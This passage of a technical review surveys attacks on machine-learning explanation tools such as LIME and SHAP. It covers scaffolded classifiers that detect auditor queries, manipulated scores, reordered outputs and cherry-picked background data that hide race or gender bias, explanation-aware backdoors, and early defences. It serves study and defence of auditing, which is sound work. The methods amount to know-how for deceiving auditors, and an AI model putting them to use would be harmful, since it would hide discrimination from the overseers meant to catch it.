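The scaffold changes only the two middle rows. Now revealing age makes no difference (1 stays 1, or 0 stays 0), and revealing education changes the output from 1 to 0, so the explainer gives age a score of 0 and education a score of −1. The lender still approves Bob and refuses Ann because of their ages. If Ann believed the explanation and went back to university for five years, the lender would refuse her again at 35.

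A 30-year-old with 16 years of education is ordinary, so nothing about that row marks it as artificial. Real datasets have more features, so an explainer's rows break more of the patterns among them and are easier to detect.

### Race-only and gender-only classifiers

Slack and colleagues tested scaffolds around classifiers that were as discriminatory as possible. On COMPAS, the biased rule labelled all African American defendants, and only them, high-risk. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is above the median. The biased rule for this dataset used only the racial make-up of the population. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, the biased rule used only gender.

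For the first two datasets, the team invented yes/no features that had no correlation with race, and the innocuous rule used one or two of them. With one feature, the rule predicted that feature's value. With two, it predicted 1 when exactly one of them was 1. On German Credit, the innocuous rule used a feature already in the data, the loan rate as a percentage of income. A real vendor would be more likely to use an existing feature, since an auditor might ask what an invented column is for.

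The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The team trained it on real rows and on copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them, and held out a tenth of each dataset for testing. The first three columns of figures show how often the explanation no longer ranked the protected feature first. The last column shows how often the scaffold built against SHAP made the same prediction as the biased rule on real rows.

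| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

(For German Credit, the "decoy" is the existing loan-rate feature. Its test set has only 100 people, so the gap between 91% and 85% is six applicants.)

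LIME almost completely failed to reveal the bias. For one COMPAS defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to zero, while the decoy's went from zero to 0.42. The scaffolds built against LIME still agreed with the biased rule on every real row, so they discriminated just as much as that rule did. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), which restates the attack more briefly, reports success on all COMPAS rows with one decoy and with two.

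LIME's rows are probably easier to recognise because its random noise turns a yes/no feature into a value such as 0.4, which no real row contains. SHAP splices together values from real rows, so a detector has to identify its rows by their odd combinations of values.

When the detector mistakes a real person for an artificial one, the innocuous rule decides that person's case. A detector that labels too many rows artificial therefore hides the bias well but also removes some of it. The agreement figures for SHAP show that these mistakes changed 9% of predictions on COMPAS. The detector probably misjudged closer to 18% of real defendants, because a decoy unrelated to race would match the biased rule about half the time by chance. On Communities and Crime, the one-decoy scaffold hid race from SHAP every time, but a quarter of real predictions no longer followed the biased rule.

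Noppel's dissertation *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026) classifies attacks on explanations and counts scaffolding as manipulation of the whole system. Noppel remarks that perfect agreement with the original model is easy to achieve this way, which fits the LIME results better than the SHAP results. Noppel also argues that accuracy is usually a more reasonable test of a manipulated model than agreement, except perhaps when the manipulated model replaces one already in use. But agreement matters more to a vendor who wants to keep discriminating.

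The attack leaves the classifier's outcomes visible. On COMPAS, an auditor who compared predictions by race would have seen nearly all African American defendants labelled high-risk and few other defendants. The attack deceives auditors who test for discrimination by checking whether the explanation attributes predictions to race.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

According to Slack and colleagues, SHAP partly resists the attack because of efficiency, the condition that the attributions must add up. The vendor wants real people to get the biased rule's predictions, so that rule produces the prediction for the explained row and for any background rows that the detector classifies as real. Efficiency forces SHAP to account for the difference between the explained row's prediction and the background predictions, even if the innocuous rule answers every query that combines values from both.

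In Ann and Bob's example this did no harm, because the two rules happen to agree about both of them. But the biased rule approves Cat, who is 50 and has 12 years of education, and the innocuous rule would not. If the auditor explains Ann against Cat, the four outputs are 1 for Cat and 0 for Ann and the two spliced rows. Whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole drop, so age and education get −0.5 each, which means the scaffold has hidden only half of the effect of age.

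The Shapley formula gives a general version of this. Suppose the detector never errs, there are $M$ features, and every spliced row looks artificial. Then

$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{1}{M}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x)-\psi(x)\bigr)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(f(r^{(b)})-\psi(r^{(b)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the value SHAP would give for the innocuous rule. The second is the disagreement between the rules on the real rows, divided equally among all the features, so the protected feature always gets a share. With many features, that share is small, and the vendor can hope that nobody notices it among the others.

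A second decoy makes it harder to hide the use of race because the innocuous rule's attribution is then split. Suppose each decoy is 1 for half of the background rows, independently of the other. If the innocuous rule copies a single decoy and predicts 1, the average prediction is 0.5 and the decoy gets the remaining 0.5. If the rule needs both decoys, each gets only 0.25. Any attribution left on race, whether from SHAP's efficiency property or from the detector's errors, can then more easily exceed that of either decoy. Slack and colleagues give the same explanation, that SHAP spreads attribution over several features when no single one carries the information.

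The team also tried detectors of varying quality on COMPAS, measuring them by F1 score, which combines the share of artificial rows that a detector catches with the share of the rows it flags that are actually artificial. A perfect score is 1. The attack on LIME needed a fairly good detector and worked very well above an F1 of about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but they changed gradually, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

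A scaffold made for LIME did not work against SHAP, but one made for SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees. Changing the explainer's settings helped the auditor much less than switching to a different explainer. The attack on LIME still worked when the team varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood from a fifth of the default to somewhat above it, or changed its measure of distance. The attack on SHAP assumed a background of 10 typical rows. Using 5 or 15 rows made no difference, and using a background of zeros made race even less visible.

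A scaffold also becomes less effective over time. As new applicants come to differ from those in the vendor's sample, the detector will mistake more of them for artificial rows, and the system will apply the innocuous rule to them. A scaffold is also hard to pass off as an accident, because anyone who can inspect the deployed system will find two classifiers and a switch between them. For auditors who can only query the system, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report a check on explanations that caught this kind of manipulation every time.

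### Makrut: the same decisions from different scores

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) showed that LIME can be misled even if an auditor guards against scaffolding by making sure that every query reaches the real model. The paper's attack, Makrut, changes the model itself, so it belongs with the fine-tuning attacks of 2019 and 2020. Unlike most of those attacks, which targeted explainers that use a network's gradients, Makrut targets an explainer that only queries the model.

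Makrut exploits the fact that LIME fits its line to a classifier's scores rather than to the decision that affects the applicant. A classifier usually produces a score for each class, which researchers call a soft label. The decision, or hard label, is the class with the highest score.

Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 0.9 to everyone aged 40 or over and 0.1 to everyone younger, and approves anyone above 0.5. LIME then has a difference of 0.8 to attribute to age. A second model that gave the same two groups 0.51 and 0.49 would approve and refuse the same applicants, but the difference due to age would be only 0.02, which modest effects of other features could exceed. If the auditor recorded only approvals and refusals, LIME would receive identical data from both models.

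Makrut trains such a model with a two-part loss like that of Heo and colleagues. The second part measures the distance between LIME's explanation and one the manipulator has chosen. Hegde and colleagues used this to make a model's explanations uninformative throughout, to hide the features an unfair model relied on, and to make a chosen explanation appear only when the input contained a particular trigger pattern. The last is a backdoor, and an auditor who never submits the pattern would not find it.

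### Reordering the scores

The attacks so far keep a model's decisions and change its explanation. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) instead starts with a model that ignores the protected feature and introduces discrimination afterwards, in a way meant to leave the explanation unchanged. The assumed attacker is a broker who hosts someone else's model. The broker has no training data and can't retrain the model, but can see the applicants' protected features and the model's scores before they are returned.

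The broker's wrapper redistributes the scores within a batch of applicants. Yuan and Dasgupta describe three versions. Dominance gives all the highest scores to one group. Mixing favours that group with a certain probability at each place in the ranking. Swapping, the mildest version, passes down the ranking once and exchanges the scores of two neighbours whenever the disfavoured one ranks higher.

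Their theoretical argument is that Shapley values cannot detect this because they depend on averages. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much gender matters, and submits one batch of rows for each set of known features. If gender is known, everyone in the batch has the same gender and the wrapper does nothing. If it is unknown, the wrapper reorders the scores, but their average stays the same. So for any set $S$ of other features,

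$$v(S\cup\{\text{gender}\})-v(S)=0$$

and the attribution of gender is zero. The catch is that this calculation explains the score a person would get in a batch without the other gender. The score that person actually receives comes from a mixed batch.

SHAP software, as Yuan and Dasgupta found, often uses the score from the mixed batch, and then efficiency gives the attack away. For a linear model, the contributions of the other features stay the same, and so does the average. Whatever the wrapper added to a person's score, or took from it, can only go to the protected feature:

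$$\phi_{\text{gender}}(x)=f'(x)-f(x)$$

where $f$ is the original score and $f'$ the score after reordering. The four applicants from the first loan example show how this works. Their original scores depend only on age and education. Suppose the broker applies dominance in favour of women.

| Applicant | Original score | Score after reordering | Decision after reordering | SHAP value of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
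| Ann | 0.25 | 0.60 | approved (was refused) | +0.35 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.25 | refused (was approved) | −0.35 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.75 | approved | +0.15 |
| Dan | 0.75 | 0.60 | approved | −0.15 |

The average is 0.55 before and after, and the SHAP values of gender are large. The broker can avoid detection only by changing scores very little. Such small changes still matter if many applicants have scores close to the cutoff.

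The experiments support this. On 500 graduate admission records, LIME and SHAP gave more attribution to the protected feature the more the wrapper disturbed the ranking, and LIME gave it more than SHAP did. With a single pass of swapping, both gave it almost none. On German Credit, dominance over everybody made gender the most important feature for 67.1% of applicants. When Yuan and Dasgupta restricted it to the top 15% of applicants, the figure fell to 1.7%, partly because most applicants' scores no longer changed and there was much less discrimination to find. The restricted attack would still matter to an employer or lender who selects only from the top.

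Unlike scaffolding, reordering can give the same applicant different scores in different batches, so a consistency check may expose the wrapper. If the auditor submits rows one at a time, the wrapper has nothing to reorder unless it stores earlier queries.

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, describe a variant that spreads the reordering over many small random swaps. They call their two methods targeted identity re-association attacks. One repeatedly swaps neighbours with a set probability. The other can also swap people a few places apart. After the attacks, SHAP's attribution for gender was effectively zero on a dataset of 520 diabetes patients. Khan and Khan say the attacks also push fairness metrics towards ideal values, so a model would pass a statistical audit as well as an explanation-based one.

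The fairness figures only partly support that claim. The table shows the difference between women's and men's rates of positive predictions (ideally zero) before the attack and across the settings tested.

| Data and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.54 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
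| German Credit, neural network | −0.06 | −0.14 to −0.05 |

In the last row, five of the six settings moved the figure away from zero, because the algorithms always move women down the ranking and men up. This narrows the gap if women started with the higher rate and usually widens it otherwise. Other metrics could get worse as this one improved. In the diabetes setting that brought the gap from 0.47 to −0.01, the difference in error rates (equalised odds) went from 0.03 to −0.26.

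Reordering the scores that people receive does narrow the gap between the groups, even if the method is arbitrary and unfair to individuals. But Khan and Khan's threat model allows someone to reorder only the scores that go into a report, in which case the audit doesn't describe the decisions people received.

The near-zero attributions are harder to reconcile with the formula above, which should attribute every change in a person's score to gender. This may be because the explainer queried the wrapper in batches that triggered few exchanges. Khan and Khan leave the relation between their attacks and SHAP's estimation methods to future work.

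### Tests on cybersecurity classifiers

Most of these attacks were first tested on a few datasets that their inventors chose. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried six published attacks on classifiers that detect phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops. The models were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. The "protected" features were technical ones, such as whether a site uses HTTPS, so the tests show whether an attack can hide a chosen feature, whatever it is.

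They report that scaffolding worked for every dataset and model. This extends the 2020 results because the biased classifiers here were ordinary trained models that used the protected feature as one of several, and the innocuous classifiers were the same kind of model trained without it. On the online-shop data, LIME had always ranked the protected feature third for one of the neural networks, but after the attack the feature dropped out of the top five. SHAP had ranked it first more than 60% of the time and ranked it lower after the attack. The scaffolds were about as accurate as the original models, even though on the intrusion data the detector misclassified roughly 9% of real test rows as artificial. Such errors have little effect on accuracy when the two classifiers agree about most cases.

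Output shuffling produced the pattern that Yuan and Dasgupta's formula predicts. In a boosted-tree model that used HTTPS to classify the phishing data, HTTPS was the second most important feature, with an average SHAP value of 0.1. Swapping reduced this to nearly zero, whereas mixing and dominance still showed up in the SHAP values. But Mia and Pritom applied the swaps to a model that didn't use HTTPS, then compared the result with the model that did. Much of the drop therefore comes from removing the feature, and the comparison doesn't show that swapping can hide that much bias.

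Makrut reduced the average LIME importance of failed logins, the protected feature in the intrusion data, from 0.35 to 0.14, and the feature fell from first place to third. The model's F1 score also fell, from 82.13 to 76.89 out of 100, but scores on the other datasets stayed close to the originals.

Two of the other attacks, which alter the input instead of the model, mostly failed. One left the ranking of features almost unchanged. The other succeeded on 8% of samples from the online-shop data and on none from the remaining datasets, although its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5%. They had published no code, so Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the attack from its description, which may explain some of the shortfall. The sixth attack changed SHAP's background data but not the model or the explained rows. It shifted the explanations on all four datasets, most clearly with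 the versions of SHAP made for linear models and neural networks.

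## 2021 to 2023: Choosing or altering the data behind an explanation

A vendor can also hide a model's reliance on a protected feature without editing or wrapping the model, by picking misleading data for the explainer. Descriptions of such attacks often don't make clear which data are biased. Hwang and colleagues, for example, write that earlier attacks worked by "biasing data or manipulating models". But a lender uses data both to train its model and, later, to explain the model's predictions. Biased explanation data affect only the explanation, whereas a lender that trains on biased data gets a different model.

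If the lender deletes from its training file most of the young applicants who repaid their loans, the new model will probably put more weight on age and give applicants different scores. An explainer that reports the larger weight is then correct. If the lender instead trains on everyone but explains Ann's score by comparing her with a few hand-picked applicants, the weight on age is still 0.02 per year and every applicant gets the same decision. Only the explanation is misleading, and anyone who can get representative rows can recompute it properly.

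In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek write the two cases differently. For explanation data,

$$X\to X'\;\Rightarrow\; g(f,X)\neq g(f,X')$$

and for training data,

$$X\to X'\;\Rightarrow\; f_\theta\to f_{\theta'}\;\Rightarrow\; g(f_\theta,X)\neq g(f_{\theta'},X)$$

where $X$ is the data, $f$ the model and $g$ the explainer. The model changes only in the second case. The survey nevertheless calls both "data poisoning", which in computer security usually means tampering with training data. Analysts also often take their background rows from the training file, so one biased file can do both kinds of damage. Most of the well-known data attacks on explanations leave the training data alone and work on a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed.

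### Bending a partial dependence plot

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the plot for age, an analyst sets everybody's age to 30, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. For a feature $c$ and a value $z$, the height of the curve is

$$\mathrm{PD}_c(X,z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\bigl(X_i^{\,c=z}\bigr)$$

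where $X_i^{\,c=z}$ is row $i$ with feature $c$ set to $z$. The curve describes the model as a whole instead of one prediction, but like a SHAP value it depends on whose rows the analyst uses.

With the lender's rule, the four applicants would score 0.35 on average if they were all 30 and 0.75 if they were all 50. Different levels of education would move the whole curve up or down, but it would still rise by 0.02 per year of age, so the lender can't hide the slope by changing the other columns. It could if age and education interacted, for example if age counted only for applicants with fewer than 14 years of education. Age would then affect Ann's and Cat's scores but not Bob's or Dan's, and the curve would rise by 0.01 per year. If the lender gave the auditor a file in which everybody had at least 14 years of education, the curve would be flat.

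Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated the search for such a file. They start from the original data $X'$ and look for altered data $X$ that minimise an attack loss. In a targeted attack the manipulator chooses a curve $T$, and the loss is the distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}(X)=\lVert \mathrm{PD}_c(X)-T\rVert$$

What they call a robustness check has no target and looks for the curve that differs most from the original:

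$$\mathcal{L}(X)=-\lVert \mathrm{PD}_c(X)-\mathrm{PD}_c(X')\rVert$$

The distance is the average squared difference between the two curves. Each curve's average is usually subtracted first, because otherwise the search tends to shift the curve up or down without changing its shape. The search never alters the column for the feature that the plot explains. An auditor examining the effect of sex, for example, receives a file with the sex column intact and other columns changed.

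They used two kinds of search, one genetic and one based on gradients. The genetic search needs only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of candidate datasets, swaps columns between them, adds random noise, and keeps the candidates with the lowest loss for the next round. The gradient search is faster but needs a model, such as a neural network, for which a computer can calculate how a small change in each cell of the table affects the loss.

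In one example, a support vector machine predicts heart attacks, and an auditor checks whether the prediction depends on the patient's sex. The team altered three other columns of the data and produced a plot that showed no such dependence. Different alterations made the same model look biased, so a competitor or a disgruntled employee could also use the method. The team also made the model's risk estimate appear to rise with age in one plot and fall with age in another.

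The next table shows how far the genetic search could move the curve for age on the heart data when it had no target. The figures are average squared changes, multiplied by a million.

| Model | Change in the curve |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 |
| Random forest | 20 |
| Gradient boosting | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 |
| Support vector machine | 451 |
| Neural network | 501 |
| Decision tree | 798 |

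The linear model hardly changed, as the loan example would suggest. The absolute changes are small even for the decision tree, whose figure corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.03 in the predicted probability.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are easier to misrepresent, and most of their results support this. On the heart data, the figure for gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, rose from 1 with ten trees to 321 with 320 trees. Larger neural networks were generally more vulnerable than small ones. But the figure for a random forest, which averages its trees, fell from 62 with ten trees to 13 with 320. The team explains the difference by the bias-variance trade-off, since averaging many trees makes a forest's predictions steadier. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can manipulate the plot.

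The study assumes that the auditor never sees the original data. Its datasets are small, and the team left out Adult and COMPAS because their data is mainly categorical and the search works by making small changes to continuous values. Baniecki and Biecek (2022) then applied the idea to SHAP in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, using prediction tasks from healthcare and finance. According to their later survey, this attack also uses a genetic search and can manipulate both explanations of single predictions and summaries of a whole model.

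### Choosing whom to compare Ann with

A lender doesn't have to alter any values to mislead SHAP. It can choose which real rows go into the background. For KernelSHAP, Ann's attribution is the average of the attributions she would get against each background row separately. The calculation for the four applicants is short:

| Ann compared with | That person's score | Attribution of age | Attribution of education |
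|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Cat | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Dan | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Average of all four | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average of Ann and Dan | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

With everybody in the background, age is the main reason for Ann's low score. With only Ann and Dan, age's attribution shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10, and education overtakes it at −0.15. The mean score of the background moves only from 0.55 to 0.50. Leaving out Cat, the oldest applicant, causes much of the shift in attributions. The rest comes from comparing Ann with herself, which contributes nothing to either feature.

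The mean score is a weak check on such a choice. Bob and Cat's mean score of 0.60 is as far from 0.55 as Ann and Dan's, but Ann's age gets −0.30 against Bob and Cat, three times what it gets against Ann and Dan.

An auditor who looks only at scores can't detect every substitution, even by comparing their full distribution. Bob and Cat both score 0.60, Bob because he is better educated and Cat because she is older. If the lender replaces Cat with a second person exactly like Bob, the background scores are still 0.25, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75, but Ann's age attribution falls to −0.15, the same as her education attribution.

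The lender can find the best background by hand with four applicants, but a company with tens of thousands of rows needs an algorithm. Researchers adapted one for SHAP from work on faking fairness statistics.

### From faked statistics to faked explanations

In 2020, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara described stealthily biased sampling, in which a company could publish a sample of its decisions as false evidence that they are fair. The company fixes how many people from each group appear with each outcome, which lets it set the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions to any value. It then chooses rows that match those counts and make the sample resemble the full data as closely as possible. According to Baniecki and Biecek's summary, the team tested the method on the COMPAS and Adult datasets and measured the trade-off between hiding more bias and avoiding detection.

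Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, adapted the method to explanations. The company in their scenario leaves the gap between the groups visible and tries to hide the reason for it. They illustrate why that may be enough with invented data about hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. Only height and muscle mass matter for the job, and the employer hires 73% of the men and 11% of the women. A model could reproduce this gap without using sex, so an auditor has to look at attributions to find out whether the model discriminates directly.

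The audit they imagine goes as follows.

1. The auditor asks for the model's output for everybody in the company's dataset, along with each person's protected group, but not for their other features.
2. The outputs show a gap between the groups. The company replies that legitimate features explain it.
3. The auditor decides to check this with SHAP, which requires complete rows. For privacy reasons, and because the calculation takes long on a large dataset, the two agree that the company will hand over $M$ rows from each group.
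4. The auditor queries the model, computes the attributions independently, and tests whether the company picked the rows at random.

The small sample wouldn't arouse suspicion, because some explainers in the SHAP software draw 100 random rows from any background dataset larger than that. Having the auditor do the calculation doesn't help either, because the company's rows will still produce the misleading result.

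To explain a gap between groups, the auditor needs what Laberge and colleagues call global Shapley values. The disadvantaged group forms the foreground $\mathcal{F}$ and the favoured group the background $\mathcal{B}$. The auditor explains every foreground row against every background row and averages the results:

$$\Phi_i=\operatorname*{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim\mathcal{F},\;z\sim\mathcal{B}}\bigl[\phi_i(f,x,z)\bigr],\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{F}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}[f(z)]$$

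The global SHAP values add up to the gap between the model's average outputs for the two groups. If Ann were the only applicant under 40 and the other three formed the favoured group, the global values would be her own SHAP values, computed against those three. A large share for the protected feature means the model uses that feature directly, and in this scenario the auditor would forbid the company to deploy the model.

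### Reweighting real people

Drawing random samples repeatedly and sending the one that looks best works poorly for the company, because in a sample of a few hundred rows the value attributed to the protected feature rarely differs much from its true value. Laberge and colleagues instead give each person in the favoured group a weight and sample according to the weights, so that people who make the explanation look better are drawn more often. They still sample the other group at random.

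As in Ann's table, the result is a weighted average of attributions against single background rows. The company can calculate all of these beforehand and then solve

$$\min_{\omega}\;\beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\hat\Phi_s\bigl(z^{(j)}\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{B},\mathcal{B}'_\omega)$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the weight of person $j$, and $\hat\Phi_s(z^{(j)})$ is the protected feature's value when that person is the whole background. The factor $\beta$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes the first term positive at the start. $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance between the original and reweighted distributions of model outputs, which is the smallest average distance the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.125 for the background of Ann and Dan, and zero when a second Bob replaces Cat.

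A large $\lambda$ keeps the outputs close to the original, and a small one hides more. The problem is a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard routing problem that computers solve efficiently. The Adult and bank marketing datasets were too large to handle at once, so the team solved it on five random subsets of 2,000 rows and averaged the weights.

The auditor applies two statistical tests to each group's sample. The Wald test compares the sample's mean output with the mean for the whole group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two distributions by finding the largest difference between their cumulative curves. Because there are four tests, the auditor requires stronger evidence from each one, so that an honest company is falsely accused at most 5% of the time. Laberge and colleagues tried this on honest samples and got false alarms in 3.8% to 5.0% of cases.

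These tests restrict the company. In the loan example, lowering the mean score from 0.55 to 0.50 is far too small a change to be significant in a sample of two. In a sample of 200 from a population with the same spread of scores, the same change would be almost four standard errors, and the Wald test would flag it. The company must therefore look for swaps like Cat for Bob, where two people have similar scores for different reasons.

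Before the audit, it also draws 100 samples for each value of $\lambda$ and runs the auditor's tests on them. It then chooses the weights that hide the most among those that trigger an alarm less than 10% of the time.

### What 46 attacks achieved

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 rows. The models were random forests and boosted trees, plus neural networks on the two datasets with few enough features. The gap in the table is the size of the average difference in model output between the two groups.

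| Dataset | Protected feature | Gap | Median cut in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 0.11 to 0.12 | about 90% |
| Bank marketing | age (30 to 60, or not) | 0.10 to 0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult | gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | population at least 90% white, or not | 0.50 to 0.54 | about 50% |

In one example on the Adult dataset, gender fell from first to sixth among the features that counted most heavily against women. Luck played some part, since the most successful attack on Adult and on Communities and Crime achieved a 90% cut, far above the median. Repeated random sampling achieved smaller cuts on every dataset, even with as much computing time as the search for weights.

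The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation, but the company had already discarded the weights that those tests would often detect. An auditor therefore gains little from a test that the company can run first. Both tests also use only outputs, and the auditor in this scenario has no full set of features to compare with the sample. An auditor who had one could check whether, for example, highly educated people were suspiciously common in the sample.

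The attack is limited because it targets one protected feature at a time, and other features can carry similar information. In the Adult dataset, marital status and family relationship partly reveal gender, so the team also tried to shrink the combined attribution of all three. In these preliminary tests, the attributions of two features shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

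The attack also applies only to interventional Shapley values, the kind that KernelSHAP and nearly all the other methods in the SHAP software compute from spliced rows. Observational Shapley values instead average over cases that share the known features, and Laberge and colleagues left an attack on them to future work.

### Why the tests caught the genetic search

Laberge and colleagues ran the genetic search of Baniecki and colleagues against the same auditor, and the tests usually detected the altered background. They detected it quickly on the marketing data and on Communities and Crime. They detected it less often on Adult, but there the search reduced gender's attribution by about 15% at most, even after two and a half hours.

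The genetic search creates new rows by swapping whole columns and adding noise to each one separately. Many of these rows are off-manifold, meaning they combine values that are unlikely to occur together in real data, and the model's outputs for them are unpredictable. The distribution of outputs therefore drifts away from the original, and the tests measure this drift. The attack loss depends only on the change in the explanation, so it does nothing to limit the drift. Laberge and colleagues suspect that the problem grows with the number of features, since each one is another chance to produce an unlikely combination.

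Reweighting avoids this because every row belongs to a real person and the Wasserstein term keeps the distribution of outputs close to the original. It may also be easier to defend if someone becomes suspicious, because a company can blame careless sampling for a convenient selection of real people but has no such excuse for falsified records.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the genetic search, because its inventors designed it to fool an auditor who doesn't have the original data. They suggested penalizing large changes in the data or in the model's average prediction, so that the attack would leave less evidence.

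### Poisoning the training data

Researchers have shown repeatedly that poisoning the training data can make a model more discriminatory. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Solans and colleagues, who added rows to a training set so that models trained on it treated one group worse. Mehrabi and colleagues added rows that resembled people from one group but had the opposite outcome, which shifted the model's decisions about that group. These attacks target fairness statistics rather than explanations, so an explainer might still describe the resulting model's bias quite accurately.

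Misleading the explainer is harder, because the added rows have to change the explanation while leaving the predictions largely unchanged. The clearest demonstration is *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, in which Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) poisoned training data to alter the explanations of chosen samples. They report that the attack was effective on two real-world datasets. According to Baniecki and Biecek, one contained tabular data on fractures and the other dog photographs, and the explainers used gradients or the network's internal activations. Zhang, Gao and Su did not test the attack on LIME or SHAP.

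*SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explainers by Noppel and Wressnegger, describes changing a target's explanation by surrounding it with poisoned training examples. The review notes that this is inefficient if it changes the explanations of only a few samples. A lender with thousands of rejected applicants would have to surround many of them. *SoK* treats the importance of training-data poisoning for attacks on explanations as an open research question.

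They also raise the possibility that developers manipulate explanations by accident. Some developers train a model to produce explanations that an expert considers correct, for example so that it recognises an object without relying on the background. This method closely resembles the fine-tuning attacks introduced by Heo and colleagues. The model may learn to ignore the background, or it may still use the background and learn only to leave it out of the explanations.

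Backdoors, which take effect only when an input contains a trigger such as a small sticker in a photograph, are the best-studied related threat. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger built backdoors that take explanations into account, and the survey by Baniecki and Biecek distinguishes three effects:

| Effect of the trigger | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling | stays the same | changes |
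| Red herring | changes | changes, to draw attention away from the new prediction |
| Full disguise | changes | stays the same |

With full disguise, an analyst would see a wrong prediction with the explanation that belongs to the right one. The experiments used small photographs and traffic signs, with explainers made for neural networks. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, but these researchers fine-tuned the model. In an earlier attack on Grad-CAM, Viering and colleagues changed the network's weights, and Makrut also changes the model itself. The backdoor results are therefore better evidence of what a manipulated model can do than of what someone with access only to the training rows could achieve.

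Explanations can also be manipulated in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends an update to a central server. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which participants also send short summaries of which features mattered. The server takes the median of these summaries and sends the result back as a common reference, and each participant adjusts its own explanations towards it. A malicious participant can send a false summary. The team tested this with participants that exaggerated the importance of one feature regardless of their data.

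When the data were spread evenly among the participants, the attack replaced 12% of the 128 most important pixels in the proposed system, compared with 23% in the alternatives. When the data were spread unevenly, it replaced 16% in the proposed system and 23% to 25% in the alternatives. The 23% is hard to interpret because it also appears for a system whose participants never share explanations, so a false summary could not reach other participants. Tampered model updates, which the threat model also allows, may explain the 23%.

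The attack that Wasif and colleagues call attribution poisoning falsifies the summary of an explanation and leaves the training rows unchanged. They also measured accuracy and consistency on Adult and German Credit, but ran the poisoning tests only on handwritten digits, which they explained with integrated gradients. None of these experiments poisoned training rows to mislead LIME or SHAP about a table of personal data, which a lender would have to do to hide the role of age.

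## 2020 to 2026: Detecting and resisting manipulated explanations

Each of these attacks depends on a condition that an auditor could in principle remove. Scaffolding needs the auditor's queries to look artificial, biased sampling needs the auditor to have no other data, and a provider that falsifies its answers during an audit needs to know which queries belong to the audit. Even so, Noppel and Wressnegger found that defences for explanations were scarce compared with defences for predictions.

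### Asking only realistic questions

KernelSHAP produces artificial rows because it fills in a person's unknown features from any background row, whether or not the values fit together. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, average over people who share the known values instead. The two definitions of what the model predicts when only the features in $S$ are known are

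$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr]$$

Researchers compute marginal (or interventional) Shapley values by splicing two rows together, and conditional (or observational) Shapley values from whole rows. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values in 2017 and used marginal values as an approximation.

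Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for realistic rows, so two models that agree on all real data get the same explanation. A scaffold's innocuous rule therefore does not affect the explanation, except where the scaffold's detector mistakes a real row for an artificial one.

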